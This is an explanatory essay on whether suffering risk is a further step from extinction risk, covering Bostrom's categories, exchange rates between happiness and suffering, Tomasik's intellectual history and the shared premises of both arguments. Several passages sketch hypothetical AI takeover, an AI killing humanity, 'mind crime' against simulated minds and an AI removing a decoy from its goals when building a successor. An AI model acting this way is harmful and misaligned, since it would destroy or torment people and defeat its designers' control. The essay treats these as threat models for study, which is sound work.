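# Suffering risk and extinction risk: one line of argument or two?

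## What are extinction risks and suffering risks, and is one a kind of the other?

An extinction risk is a risk that humanity dies out. A suffering risk, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, far more than has ever existed on Earth. Researchers who study the very long-term future worry about both, usually with advanced AI in mind, but disagree about how they are related. Some see suffering risk as the next stop after extinction risk on the "train to crazy town". This is a term used by effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources) for a line of moral reasoning that leads to ever stranger conclusions. Others see suffering risk as a separate concern, which a person can reach without ever having worried about extinction.

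The disagreement is partly about definitions. Some writers classify suffering risk as a kind of existential risk, a wider category that also includes extinction, while others want to treat suffering risk and existential risk as separate categories.

### Four terms

Arguments about both risks rely on expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. On this measure, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 5,000 people is worth as much as saving five for certain, so large stakes can make up for small probabilities. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), the philosopher Nick Bostrom supposes that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can support a billion people at a time, which leaves room for at least 10¹⁶ lives of normal length. If a catastrophe would prevent all of these lives, then lowering its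 probability by a millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸) is worth a hundred million lives in expectation (10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸).

That calculation treats the absence of people who will never exist as a loss. The total view supports this because it holds that an outcome is better the larger its sum of welfare, so adding happy lives improves it. The philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) observes in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that the total view quite naturally implies that early extinction would be enormously bad. This follows less clearly from "person-affecting" views, which hold, roughly, that what matters is how things go for particular people.

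Anyone who adds up welfare also has to decide how to weigh suffering against happiness. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor discuss this in *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group focused mainly on suffering risk. They use "exchange rate" to mean how much happiness it takes, by a person's own values, to outweigh a given amount of suffering. Suppose a future holds 100 units of happiness and 10 of suffering. If one unit of happiness outweighs one of suffering, the future's net value is 100 − 10 = +90. If it takes 20 units of happiness, the net value is 100 − 200 = −100, and an empty universe would be better. With happiness H, suffering S and exchange rate r, the future is worth having only if H/S is greater than r. Some moral views do not allow any finite exchange rate.

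The last term is artificial sentience, the capacity of a non-biological system to have experiences, including suffering. It matters here because of how many artificial minds there could be. Bostrom's lower bound for the human life that the reachable universe could support is 10³⁴ years if people remain biological, and 10⁵⁴ subjective years if future minds are mostly emulations, software that reproduces the workings of a brain. In a conference talk, the Center on Long-Term Risk's *S-risks* (2017), Max Daniel grants that philosophers of mind do not all agree on whether artificial sentience is possible, but says that most of the positions they hold today allow for it, at least in principle. Suffering risk doesn't strictly depend on artificial sentience. A civilisation that spread wild animals to other planets, along with hunger and parasites, could cause suffering on a vast scale without any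 sentient machines.

### Bostrom's category

The wider category, existential risk, came first. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined it as a risk whose outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". This includes extinction, but also outcomes in which people or their successors survive with their potential curtailed, such as a civilisation that collapses and never recovers or a world government that permanently blocks progress.

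Bostrom derived the category from a grid. One axis is scope, the size of the group at risk. The other, which he first called intensity and later severity, is how badly the risk would affect each member of the group. The theft of a car is personal and endurable, and a fatal crash is personal and terminal. A recession in one country is local and endurable, and genocide is local and terminal. The thinning of the ozone layer is global but endurable. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom counts life imprisonment and permanent enslavement as terminal, along with death, because they severely reduce a person's chances of living the life they aspire to.

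In the 2013 paper, Bostrom extended both axes. Scope now ran from a single person to "pan-generational", meaning all or almost all future generations. Severity ran from barely noticeable to "crushing", meaning death or a permanent and drastic fall in the quality of life. He defined existential risks as those that are *at least* pan-generational and *at least* crushing. In a footnote, he explained that he wrote "at least" because one could extend scope to catastrophes that also destroy the potential of the rest of the reachable universe to produce intelligent beings ("cosmic scope"), and severity to states that are much worse than death according to some theories of value ("hellish severity"). He wrote that he would not explore these possibilities.

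### A corner of the grid or a category of its own

Daniel did explore them. In the Center on Long-Term Risk talk, he compares a fatal car crash with a lifetime of torture without hope of escape, which is arguably worse for the victim. He also points to hens in battery cages, whose lives many people judge to be so bad that it would be better not to breed them. An outcome can therefore be more severe than death. He defines a suffering risk as a risk of "severe suffering on a cosmic scale", vastly exceeding all the suffering on Earth to date. He says such a risk is about as severe as factory farming but far larger in scope. He calls suffering risks the worst existential risks because they have the largest possible scope and severity. Popular introductions describe this as taking Bostrom's categories "a step further", which on the diagram means moving one box up and one box to the right.

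The diagram can mislead, though, because it puts two kinds of badness on a single axis of severity. Up to extinction, a move to the right means losing more of what is good, but beyond extinction it means adding something bad. Only someone who has already decided how to weigh the two against each other can say how far apart they lie on the axis. On the total view, extinction is terrible because it prevents future lives, while a suffering risk is terrible because of the lives that do take place. ignoranceprior, Bensinger and eFish make a similar observation in *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a wiki entry on the Alignment Forum, an online forum for AI safety research. They place suffering risks inside existential risk, as Daniel does, but remark that most existential risks would drastically reduce the number of conscious experiences in the future, whereas suffering risks are frightening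 because of the bad experiences they would create.

Althaus and Gloor had drawn the boundary differently the year before, for the same research group (then called the Foundational Research Institute). They call Bostrom's definition "unfortunate" because it groups catastrophes that would fill the future with suffering together with extinction and failed potential. They use "existential risks" only for risks of "mere" extinction or failed potential, and treat suffering risks as a separate category. They also objected that people often used "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably, without any reference to how good or bad the future would be. One of their examples is the 2016 mission statement of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which described the centre's subject as "human extinction-level risks". When the terms are used this way, suffering risks nominally count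 as existential risks, but in practice nobody discusses them.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor also give a counterexample to the claim that every suffering risk is an existential risk. Suppose a future already contains 10³⁵ happy individuals, and some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. They count this as a suffering risk because the amount of misery is immense. But the happy still outnumber the unhappy by ten billion to one, so Althaus and Gloor do not count it as an existential risk, except perhaps in the weak sense that the future would have been better if the 10²⁵ had been happy too.

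Whether the example works depends on the exchange rate, and one can calculate how much. Assume that each unhappy life contains as much suffering as each happy life contains happiness. At a rate of one to one the event subtracts 10²⁵ from 10³⁵, one part in ten billion, and hardly anyone would call that a drastic loss of potential. At a rate of r the lost fraction is

r × 10²⁵ / 10³⁵ = r / 10¹⁰.

Greaves considers defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity's future. She suggests 90% as a possible threshold and says that 50% would also be reasonable. For the event in the example to cause a 50% loss, the exchange rate r would have to be five billion. So the example works for almost anyone with a finite exchange rate, including people who give suffering a thousand or a million times the weight of happiness. It fails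 for those who hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering of this kind, because for them the event ruins the future.

In a passage that the Center on Long-Term Risk updated in 2019, Daniel concedes that some suffering risks may not be existential risks. His example is a harder case, a universe in which one quarter is full of suffering and three quarters are full of happiness. If suffering and happiness count equally, this universe has half the value of one that is happy throughout. If suffering counts more than three times as much as happiness, the universe is worse than nothing. Daniel notes that regarding such a universe as humanity's full potential seems to require the view that its happiness or other goods outweigh the suffering. He adds that many people find it plausible that ensuring a flourishing future matters more than preventing that suffering, while his own organisation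 holds suffering-focused views, which give special or overriding priority to reducing suffering.

A smaller difference is what the suffering must exceed to count as "cosmic". Daniel compares it with the suffering on Earth so far. Althaus and Gloor compare it with the expected future suffering that present actions can influence. By their definition, an event could cause more suffering than Earth has ever seen and still not qualify, if people had reason to expect far more suffering from other sources they could also influence. Daniel's comparison is easier to apply, and the Alignment Forum entry uses it.

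### Why the word "potential" leaves the question open

Bostrom acknowledged that his concept of existential risk is partly evaluative. His 2013 paper divides existential risks into four classes. It defines two of them, human extinction and permanent stagnation, in purely descriptive terms. The other two, flawed realisation and subsequent ruination, require a value judgement. In flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity but realises only a small part of the value it could have. In subsequent ruination, a good start later goes permanently wrong. A technologically advanced civilisation full of misery would normally fall under one of these two classes, so classifying it requires a value judgement. Someone who thinks a cosmic future is worth having only if it is free of severe suffering will count every suffering risk as an existential risk, more or less by definition. A classical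 utilitarian, who weighs happiness and suffering equally, will count only some of them.

Whether extinction counts as an existential catastrophe can also depend on values. In 2002 Bostrom wrote that if it were better not to exist, humanity's collective suicide should not count as an existential disaster. He noted that his category of sudden extinctions implicitly assumed that it is not better. By 2013 he counted all premature extinction as existential catastrophe, even if some theory of value would find it relatively benign, and his definition no longer required such a catastrophe to be bad all things considered.

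Greaves meets the same difficulty from the opposite direction. Her preferred approach uses extinction as a benchmark, defining an existential catastrophe as any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. If V is the expected value of humanity's future compared with immediate painless extinction, then extinction loses 100% of V and a future worse than extinction loses more than 100%, so the worst suffering risks fall within the category. But the method works only if V is large and positive. Greaves notes that views with a very strong priority for reducing suffering are less likely to imply that extinction would be bad, and for people who hold them the benchmark no longer identifies catastrophes. She says they would need a different benchmark and leaves open what it should be. This way of classifying suffering risk may therefore fail for the people most concerned about it.

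### Four combinations

If we ask only whether humanity survives and whether there is astronomical suffering, all four combinations of answers are possible. Three of the AI examples below come from a similar table by ignoranceprior and colleagues, which covers only existential risks.

| | No astronomical suffering | Astronomical suffering |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanity survives** | A flourishing future, or an AI that keeps humans as pets and limits their growth | A thriving civilisation whose computers run vast numbers of suffering minds |
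| **Humanity dies out** | An AI that kills everyone and creates no further minds | An AI that kills everyone and then simulates many suffering alien civilisations |

Existential risk includes everything in the bottom row. In the top left cell, it includes the humans kept as pets but not the flourishing future. Whether it includes the thriving civilisation at the top right is disputed, for the reasons shown by the 10²⁵ example.

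By "humanity" Bostrom means Earth-originating intelligent life, not the species *Homo sapiens*, and the AI in the bottom-right cell may fit that description because people built it. If it does, it has killed every human being without annihilating Earth-originating intelligent life, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe only because it curtails that life's potential. Greaves requires sentience as well as intelligence, but she adds that a takeover by AI that feels nothing, together with human extinction, need not be an existential catastrophe if the AI goes on to create large numbers of beings with high welfare. In the bottom-right cell, the same takeover is followed by large numbers of miserable beings. Anyone who gives these simulated minds moral weight will probably regard the deaths of the humans as the smaller part of the disaster.

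Hyperexistential risk seems to be another name for this. Bostrom (2014) used "hyper existential catastrophe" for "some hell scenario" in *Crucial Considerations and Wise Philanthropy*, a talk on how new considerations can overturn a plan. *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, defines the risk as a "fate worse than death", meaning any AI outcome worse than quickly killing everyone and filling the universe with paperclips. *Hellish existential catastrophe*, by Pablo, Gertler and Leo, uses the terms hellish and hyperexistential catastrophe for one that destroys humanity's long-term potential and also creates negative value on an astronomical scale.

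Whether something is a suffering risk depends on how much suffering there is, while whether it is a hyperexistential risk depends on whether the outcome as a whole is worse than extinction. ignoranceprior and colleagues suggest that all suffering risks are arguably hyperexistential, since a universe tiled with severe suffering would probably be worse than death. That is right about a universe tiled with suffering but wrong about the one with 10³⁵ happy inhabitants, which is better than an empty universe at any exchange rate below ten billion. They also doubt that all hyperexistential risks are suffering risks, and they seem right. For someone who thinks that permanent, universal enslavement is worse than extinction even when the slaves are content, such enslavement is a hyperexistential risk but not a suffering risk.

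### Three senses of "further step"

Even if everyone agreed that suffering risks are a kind of existential risk, nothing would follow about whether to work on them or why. Leukaemia is a kind of cancer, but people have reasons to fund leukaemia research that don't depend on any argument about cancer in general. Daniel himself warns against reading too much into the word "worst". He rejects the argument that since the best thing to do is to prevent the worst risks, and suffering risks are the worst risks, the best thing to do is to prevent suffering risks. "Worst" in his sense covers only scope and severity, not how probable a risk is, how far anyone can reduce it, or how many people are already trying.

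So the claim that suffering risk is a further step beyond extinction risk must be about something other than classification, such as logic, history or practice. The extinction argument is that preventing extinction is a top priority because extinction would mean losing a vast good future. The suffering argument is that preventing astronomical suffering is a top priority because the future could contain vast amounts of it. Suffering risk is a further step in logic if the suffering argument has the extinction argument among its premises. It is also a further step, in a somewhat different sense, if anyone who accepts the extinction argument must also accept the suffering argument.

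The historical claim is that concern about astronomical suffering, along with the term s-risk, grew out of concern about extinction. This could be true even if the logical claim is false. Chemistry, for example, grew out of alchemy but doesn't depend on any of its premises.

Bostrom's 2014 talk gives an early reason to doubt the practical claim that people who take suffering risk seriously should do more of what opponents of extinction already do, and with greater urgency. He had proposed, as a rule of thumb, that people maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. But he said that if there were a big risk of a hell scenario, one might want to accept slightly more existential risk to make that scenario less likely.

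## Where did concern about astronomical suffering come from?

The view that suffering deserves more weight than happiness is older than the literature on existential risk. In a note to *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), the philosopher Karl Popper denied that suffering and happiness are morally symmetrical. He proposed that people seek the least avoidable suffering for all, instead of the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Philosophers now call views of this kind negative utilitarianism. But Popper was writing about politics, and gave no reason to expect suffering on a cosmic scale. That expectation came mainly from writers on wild animals, who argued that most sentient lives may be miserable, and writers on existential risk, who argued that the future could contain an astronomical number of minds.

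The economist Yew-Kwang Ng made the argument about animals in *Towards Welfare Biology* (1995). Brian Tomasik calls this paper a manifesto for rigorously assessing wild animals' welfare in *How I Started Writing about Wild-Animal Suffering*. Ng argued for the "Buddhist premise" that suffering outweighs happiness in nature, on the grounds that most species have more offspring than survive to maturity. If a pair of fish in a stable population produces 10,000 hatchlings, on average two live to breed and the other 9,998 die early, many from hunger or predators. Most lives in the species are then bad if hatchlings can suffer and the pleasures of their short lives don't make up for their deaths, though both conditions are open to dispute.

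The philosopher David Pearce reached a similar view of nature in *The Hedonistic Imperative*, a manifesto for abolishing suffering with biotechnology. He wrote of a "Disneyfied conception of Mother Nature" that hides how brutal Darwinian life is. Pearce also coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions" for sending probes to other planets to relieve the suffering of any wild animals there. So concern for animal welfare can extend to other planets without any thought of human extinction.

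### From Peter Singer to a focus on suffering

Tomasik brought the two lines of thought together over about six years. He ran his high school's environmental club for three years and expected to become an environmental lawyer. In May 2005 he read essays by Peter Singer, the best-known utilitarian writer on animals, and concluded that animals can suffer and matter ethically. At first he assumed, as most environmentalists do, that protecting wild habitats was good for the animals in them.

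He began to doubt this within months. In July he read in a book by the philosopher Bernard Rollin that insects might be sentient, and spent several minutes thinking about how much suffering the world would contain if they were. On 17 October he wrote to Singer to ask whether insects' lives might be bad on balance, since many live only for days or weeks before what is presumably a painful death. He also asked whether, if so, a utilitarian would have to support destroying the rainforest to prevent so many painful lives.

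Singer had touched on this question in *Practical Ethics*, where he discussed a dam that would flood a valley in which animals would otherwise go on living for thousands of years. He remarked that one might question whether such lives contain more pleasure than pain, but thought that at this point the idea of calculating benefits became almost absurd. Tomasik tried to do the calculation anyway, spending the summer of 2006 on a long mathematical analysis of how various environmental policies affect wild-animal suffering. He used some of it in an essay on the predominance of suffering over happiness in the wild, first published in 2007.

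Tomasik's values changed in the same period. On his website, Essays on Reducing Suffering, he describes himself before 2006 as "a very ordinary utilitarian" along Singer's lines. He thought happiness was important and creating more of it was a moral priority, even in beings who did not yet exist. During 2006 he came to believe that happiness could not compare with the awfulness of experiences like torture. He credits the change to Pearce's writing and to a friend who felt that happiness could not outweigh extreme suffering. Pearce also encouraged him to start the website and reserved its first domain name. In 2008 Tomasik changed its title from "A Collection of Essays on Utilitarianism" to "Essays on Reducing Suffering". He no longer endorsed conventional utilitarianism, and he thought the word put people off, whereas almost everyone supports reducing suffering.

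In 2005, Tomasik held the view of happy lives that underlies the extinction argument, and he thought it a priority to create happy beings. He had moved away from that view several years before he wrote about astronomical suffering, which is fairly good evidence that his motive did not come from the extinction argument. He came to suffering risk after he became less committed to one of that argument's premises, rather than by accepting the whole argument and extending it.

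This evidence is limited because both accounts are recollections. One is specifically about how he came to write about wild animals, so it is not surprising that it doesn't mention Bostrom or existential risk. He may well have been reading about both subjects at once. The letter to Singer is better evidence because it dates from the time. It also has the same structure as his worry about space six years later, with insects in place of simulated minds and the rainforest in place of a colonised galaxy.

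### The 2011 essay and what it borrowed

*Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) describes several ways settling space could multiply suffering. People might take wild animals to other planets. Humanity's descendants might run vast numbers of simulations, including simulations of nature in which most animals die painfully soon after birth. An advanced AI might rely on "suffering subroutines", component programs similar enough to the pain processes in a brain that they suffer. There might also be sources of suffering that nobody has imagined yet.

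The overproduction of offspring that Ng described recurs in the simulations, but much of the rest comes from writing about existential risk. Tomasik begins with Bostrom's paper *The Future of Human Evolution*, in which competition gradually replaces beings who value fun and relationships with beings who are merely better at competing. Bostrom thought this could be prevented only by a "singleton", a single agent or governing structure able to control evolution. Tomasik adds that a singleton might not have human values either.

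Tomasik also discusses the paperclip maximiser, a standard example in the AI-risk literature of an AI that takes over the world in pursuit of a pointless goal. He argues that such an AI might cause suffering as it spread, even though it would also prevent some by wiping out any wild animals on other planets. In his view, a generally intelligent paperclip maximiser would do science, perhaps including experiments on sentient creatures, and its mines and factories would need large numbers of intelligent robots, some of which might be sentient too.

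The literature on AI shifted Tomasik's attention from animals to computers. Humans might spread animals through space by terraforming, or making planets habitable, but he notes that this should take at least thousands of years, while he expects human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most. Digital minds don't need habitable planets, so terraforming may turn out to be irrelevant. They could also use far more energy, since Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light. A civilisation that captured most of the rest could run many orders of magnitude more minds than biology supports.

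The total suffering in a future is N × s, where N is the number of minds and s is the average suffering per mind. Tomasik's reading about animals and torture informed his view of s, while Bostrom and the AI-risk literature strongly influenced his view of N. The size of N matters a lot, because if only one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives is miserable, that is still 10¹³ miserable lives, nearly a hundred times the number of people who have ever lived.

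People interested in the long-term future also influenced the essay directly. Tomasik says a question from Rob Wiblin, then active in the young effective altruism movement, inspired it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, persuaded him to add a discussion of cooperation with people who want to colonise space. Tomasik resisted the idea at first.

It is harder to say exactly when Tomasik borrowed each idea. He revised the essay heavily in 2012 and 2013 and last updated it in July 2019, so some of the current text may not have been there in December 2011. But sentient simulations, suffering subroutines, singletons and paperclip maximisers all appear in another essay, which he wrote for a utilitarian discussion forum and was updating in March 2013.

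The forum essay is the strongest evidence that concern about astronomical suffering grew out of concern about extinction. In it, Tomasik takes up Bostrom's argument in *Astronomical Waste* that making sure humanity can settle space matters more than settling it quickly. He asks what people who give priority to suffering should think of friends and allies who accept this argument and work against extinction. He then considers whether each of several organisations doing such work, including the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, was likely to increase or reduce suffering. He could hardly have written the essay without the literature on existential risk, though he was writing as a critic. He accepts that the future could be as large as Bostrom claimed, but questions whether that would be good.

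### From a Facebook group to a research institute

The people who turned these essays into a research programme met through a Facebook group about wild animal suffering. Tomasik started the group, called "Most of the world's animal suffering occurs in the wild", in 2010. It gained about 70 members within weeks, then went quiet. A friend revived it in March 2012, and Tomasik met two later close collaborators there, Adriano Mannino and Lukas Gloor.

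The Foundational Research Institute dates from July 2013. According to Timelines' *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, a volunteer-written chronology, Tomasik opened a Facebook poll on 11 July to name a new organisation that would research future suffering. In October he left his job at Microsoft, where he had worked on Bing's search results, to concentrate on research. According to EA Forum's wiki entry *Brian Tomasik*, he co-founded the institute, which became the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2020.

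Animals remained a large part of the institute's work for some years. The Foundational Research Institute's *Research Plans 2016* (2016) called life in the wild the greatest source of suffering on the planet, and credited Tomasik, Ng, Pearce and the philosopher Oscar Horta with starting a movement to reduce it. The institute planned up to three full-time positions under Tomasik's supervision and asked for $180,000 to fund two years of work. Some projects were purely biological, such as finding out whether levels of the stress hormone cortisol reveal anything about the welfare of wild animals. One project connected animals with the far future through a survey of whether vegetarians and environmentalists are more or less likely than others to favour terraforming and the spread of life to other planets.

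These plans were an appeal for donations to the wild-animal programme, so they emphasise it. The institute also worked on AI and had links with people who worried about extinction. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with existential risks, announced its first grants for AI safety research. Timelines lists Kaj Sotala, a researcher at the Foundational Research Institute, among the recipients. The Foundational Research Institute was already two years old, though, and a grant to one of its researchers is weak evidence of why anyone founded it.

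The Facebook group led directly to the work that established suffering risk as a subject. Gloor, whom Tomasik had met in the group, co-wrote the September 2016 article with David Althaus. Max Daniel then introduced s-risks to a wider audience in June 2017 at EA Global in Boston, an effective altruism conference. He called them "the worst existential risks" in the full title of his talk.

That title helps to explain why suffering risk came to look like a further step in the argument about extinction risk. Many people in the effective altruism movement already knew the term "existential risk", and Daniel used it to explain the new one. Someone who learned of suffering risk this way would have seen it as an extreme version of extinction risk. Tomasik, however, had come to the idea through concern about insects and wild animals. So the order in which a typical listener learned the two ideas is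 poor evidence of the order in which their originators came to them.

### Worst cases in writing about existential risk

People who wrote about existential risk also considered outcomes worse than extinction. Bostrom did so in a 2002 paper, before Tomasik had written anything. The paper divides existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers". In a shriek, some form of advanced posthuman civilisation comes about, but it realises only a very narrow band of what is possible and desirable. One example is an emulated human mind that keeps making itself smarter until it dominates everyone else. The world would then reflect that mind's preferences, and Bostrom adds in brackets that in a worst case such a world "would be worse than worthless".

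Bostrom does not develop the remark. He defines a shriek by the gap between what humanity gets and what it could have had, so both a dull but mildly pleasant world and a hell could qualify. Some later readers associated the category more closely with suffering than he did. Moore (2016), in a popular guide to Bostrom's categories, describes a shriek in which a badly designed superintelligence makes humanity miserable forever. He compares it with "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", Harlan Ellison's short story about a computer that torments the last human beings. In Bostrom's own entry on flawed superintelligence, the machine takes over and carries out the faulty goals it was given, and Bostrom neither says nor rules out that people would suffer.

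*Endgame Philosophy*, a chapter of the book *Calamity Theory*, objects that Bostrom's category of existential risk excludes worldwide disasters that cause mass suffering without extinction. This is true of disasters from which humanity could recover. Bostrom says that a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be an "endurable" risk, however horrible. But such an empire could count as existential if it lasted forever, because it would permanently curtail humanity's potential, not because of the suffering it caused.

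Bostrom came much closer to suffering risk in his book *Superintelligence* (2014) with the idea of "mind crime", the mistreatment of computational processes that matter morally. A LessWrong wiki entry gives the example of an AI that tries to predict human behaviour by simulating people in such detail that the simulations are conscious. The simulated people suffer through the scenarios the AI tests, and then the AI discards them. This could all happen without affecting the world outside the computer, so even an AI that its designers had successfully confined might commit mind crime. Another LessWrong entry mentions an AI containing trillions of suffering conscious beings.

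*Superintelligence* discusses mind crime alongside two other kinds of failure. The EA Forum's *Malignant AI failure mode* lists these as perverse instantiation, in which an AI achieves its goals in a way its programmers did not intend, and infrastructure profusion, in which it turns much of the accessible universe into equipment for pursuing some goal. One of the best-known books on existential risk from AI therefore discussed suffering on a huge scale three years before Daniel's talk. Tomasik cannot have got the idea of suffering subroutines from the book, since he was already writing about them by March 2013, and others may also have had the same worry before Bostrom named it.

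Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first researchers on AI risk, came to consider worst-case outcomes through a problem in AI design. His Arbital page on hyperexistential risk argues that if engineers gave an AI a complete description V of everything people value, a single error that flipped the sign would make it maximise −V and seek out the worst possible world. An extortionist could also use V to work out which threat would be most effective. He therefore recommends keeping early AI systems far from any design that could produce a fate worse than death.

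Yudkowsky explains why adding a decoy to an AI's goals would not protect against a flipped sign. The engineers would tell the AI that the worst thing in the universe, worse than any torture, is a piece of paper with a particular meaningless number on it. If the sign flipped, the AI would fill the universe with these pieces of paper, which is no worse than filling it with paperclips. But the AI could work out that nobody would produce the paper if the AI's goals didn't mention it, so it would have a reason to remove the decoy when it designed its successor. Yudkowsky prefers not to give an early AI a full account of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death.

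This reasoning doesn't require suffering-focused ethics, since someone who weighs happiness and suffering equally also has good reason not to build a machine that is one error away from minimising everything they value. The page was last updated in December 2017, after both the Althaus and Gloor article and Daniel's talk, so it isn't evidence that researchers on AI risk thought of this first. But its argument differs from Tomasik's and doesn't appear to draw on concern for wild animals.

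Suffering was still a minor theme in this literature. Sotala and Gloor observe that earlier work on superintelligent AI had mostly treated human extinction, caused by an AI indifferent to humanity, as the worst outcome. Bostrom raised the subject of suffering in his remark in brackets and his idea of mind crime, but neither shows that he or anyone else had made preventing it a priority.

### Why the history does not settle the logic

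Tomasik drew on Bostrom mainly for a description of what could happen, which doesn't make the suffering argument dependent on the extinction argument. The claim that a civilisation spread across the stars could run an enormous number of minds is about physics and engineering. A person can accept it without accepting that it would be a loss if those minds never existed. To show a logical dependence, one would have to find a premise that the suffering argument needs and that nobody can reasonably accept while rejecting the extinction argument.

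The two arguments may share assumptions even though his motive arose independently. Charles Darwin and Alfred Russel Wallace arrived at natural selection separately, but both relied on Thomas Malthus's claim that populations tend to outgrow their food supply. An error in that claim would have weakened both their arguments. Similarly, one person may come to suffering risk from concern for animal welfare and another to extinction risk from concern for future generations, and both may rely on the same assumption about how to treat small probabilities or how much the distant future matters.

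## Which premises do the two arguments share?

The extinction argument and the suffering argument share most of their premises. Both depend on the claims that the future could be large, that the beings who will live in it matter morally, and that people today can influence it. They differ on whether creating happy lives is good and how heavily suffering weighs against happiness.

### The extinction argument

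*Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins by estimating how many potential lives are lost when space settlement is delayed. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has roughly 10¹³ stars. The paper uses estimates that very advanced technology could get 10⁴² computing operations per second from each star and that a human brain performs about 10¹⁷. The supercluster could then run 10³⁸ simulated human minds at once (10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷). If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ per second. Even without simulated minds, at ten billion biological people per star, the loss is more than 10¹³ potential lives per second.

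Bostrom thought that safety mattered far more than settling space quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically affect would last for years or decades. A delay of ten million years would lose only 1% of a billion-year future, so it would be roughly offset by making humanity one percentage point more likely to have that future at all. Later writers mostly use "astronomical waste" to mean the loss from failed expansion, not delayed expansion, according to the wiki entry *Astronomical waste*.

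Together with Bostrom's 2013 paper, this gives an argument with seven premises:

1. The future could contain an astronomical number of lives.
2. A life counts for the same whenever it takes place.
3. Value adds up across lives, so two equally good lives are worth twice as much as one.
4. A happy life adds value even if the person would otherwise never have existed.
5. The lives in humanity's future would, on the whole, be worth living.
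6. People today can make extinction less likely.
7. People who want to do good impartially should maximise expected value.

If all seven are true, preventing extinction is a top priority. Bostrom states most of them openly and says one could relax some of them. He calls it a "weak assumption" that future lives would be worthwhile. His reasons are that people commonly think present lives are, and that a civilisation able to settle the supercluster could probably provide at least minimally good conditions. But such a civilisation might not do so for every mind it created, and the suffering argument depends on that possibility.

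Bostrom's own conclusion was stronger and covered existential risk in general. He held that reducing it should be priorities one to four for standard utilitarians. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* disputes this even for people who give overriding weight to the far future, arguing that many other ways of improving that future have comparable expected value.

### The suffering argument

DiGiovanni's *Beginner’s guide to reducing s-risks* (2023), written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, sets out three premises. The first is longtermism: people ought to focus on the long-term future because most beings who matter morally may live there and because it is feasible to help them. The second is that reducing intense suffering ought to be among the top priorities for anyone with that focus. The third is that the most effective way to do so is to avoid the worst plausible outcomes. Baumann (2020),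 in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks*, uses essentially the same three. In as much detail as the extinction argument, they come to eight:

1. The future could contain an astronomical number of sentient beings.
2. A being's suffering counts for the same whenever it takes place.
3. Suffering adds up across beings.
4. There is a non-negligible chance that vast numbers of these beings will suffer severely.
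5. Preventing intense suffering ought to be among the top priorities.
6. People today can predictably make such outcomes less likely or less bad.
7. Most of the future suffering that people can prevent, weighted by probability, lies in the worst outcomes.
8. People who want to do good impartially should maximise expected value.

Althaus and Gloor argue, in an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that the chance of astronomical suffering is not negligible because such suffering might come about by many routes. If there were ten independent routes, each with a probability of 1%, the chance of at least one would be nearly 10%. These numbers are only an illustration, and real routes may not be independent.

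The claim that preventing suffering ought to be a top priority can rest on values or on facts. Some people think suffering matters more than happiness. Others weigh the two equally but think an extra hour or dollar would prevent more suffering than it would create happiness, perhaps because so few people are working on the problem. DiGiovanni accepts both kinds of reason, so suffering-focused ethics can support this premise but is not required for it.

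The extinction argument focuses on worst outcomes, much like the suffering argument. Bostrom quotes a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the greater difference between peace and the war with survivors. He thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater, because only the war without survivors destroys the rest of human history. Baumann compares a future without severe suffering, a future with about as much as there is now, and a future with astronomical suffering. On the worst-case view, reducing astronomical suffering to today's level matters much more than going from today's level to no severe suffering, even after allowing for the lower probability of astronomical suffering. Parfit and Baumann both rely on the premise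 that what could happen in a vast future is far greater in scale than what has happened so far. Baumann supports only a moderate focus on worst cases, because it is unclear how much of the expected suffering lies in them.

Neither argument relies on maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case outcome. Bostrom points out that nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, so under maximin everyone should do whatever is best assuming extinction is coming, which would be to start partying. The suffering argument depends on both how probable the worst outcomes are and how bad they are.

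### Comparing the premises

The philosopher Nick Beckstead, in *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, lists four ethical questions on which the priority of existential risk depends. He answers that it is important that people exist in the future, that each further period of flourishing adds no less value than the one before, that we should not discount future benefits, and that we should maximise expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes. The suffering argument needs the same answers about discounting and gambles. It also needs further suffering to matter no less than earlier suffering, but it doesn't need people's existence in the future to be important.

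| | Extinction argument | Suffering argument | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Size of the future** | A vast number of possible lives | A vast number of possible sentient beings | Shared |
| **Moral weight of future beings** | The same as for present beings | The same as for present beings | Shared |
| **Adding up across beings** | Must hold for happy lives | Must hold for suffering | Shared, but more demanding for the extinction argument |
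| **Power to influence the outcome** | People can make extinction less likely | People can tell which futures would be worst and make them less likely | Shared, but more demanding for the suffering argument |
| **Powerful AI** | One source of risk among several | The main candidate for locking in a bad future | Strictly necessary to neither, more important to the suffering argument |
| **Artificial sentience** | Multiplies the number of possible lives | Part of many scenarios, but not all | Strictly necessary to neither |
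| **Value of creating happy lives** | Essential | Unnecessary | Extinction argument only |
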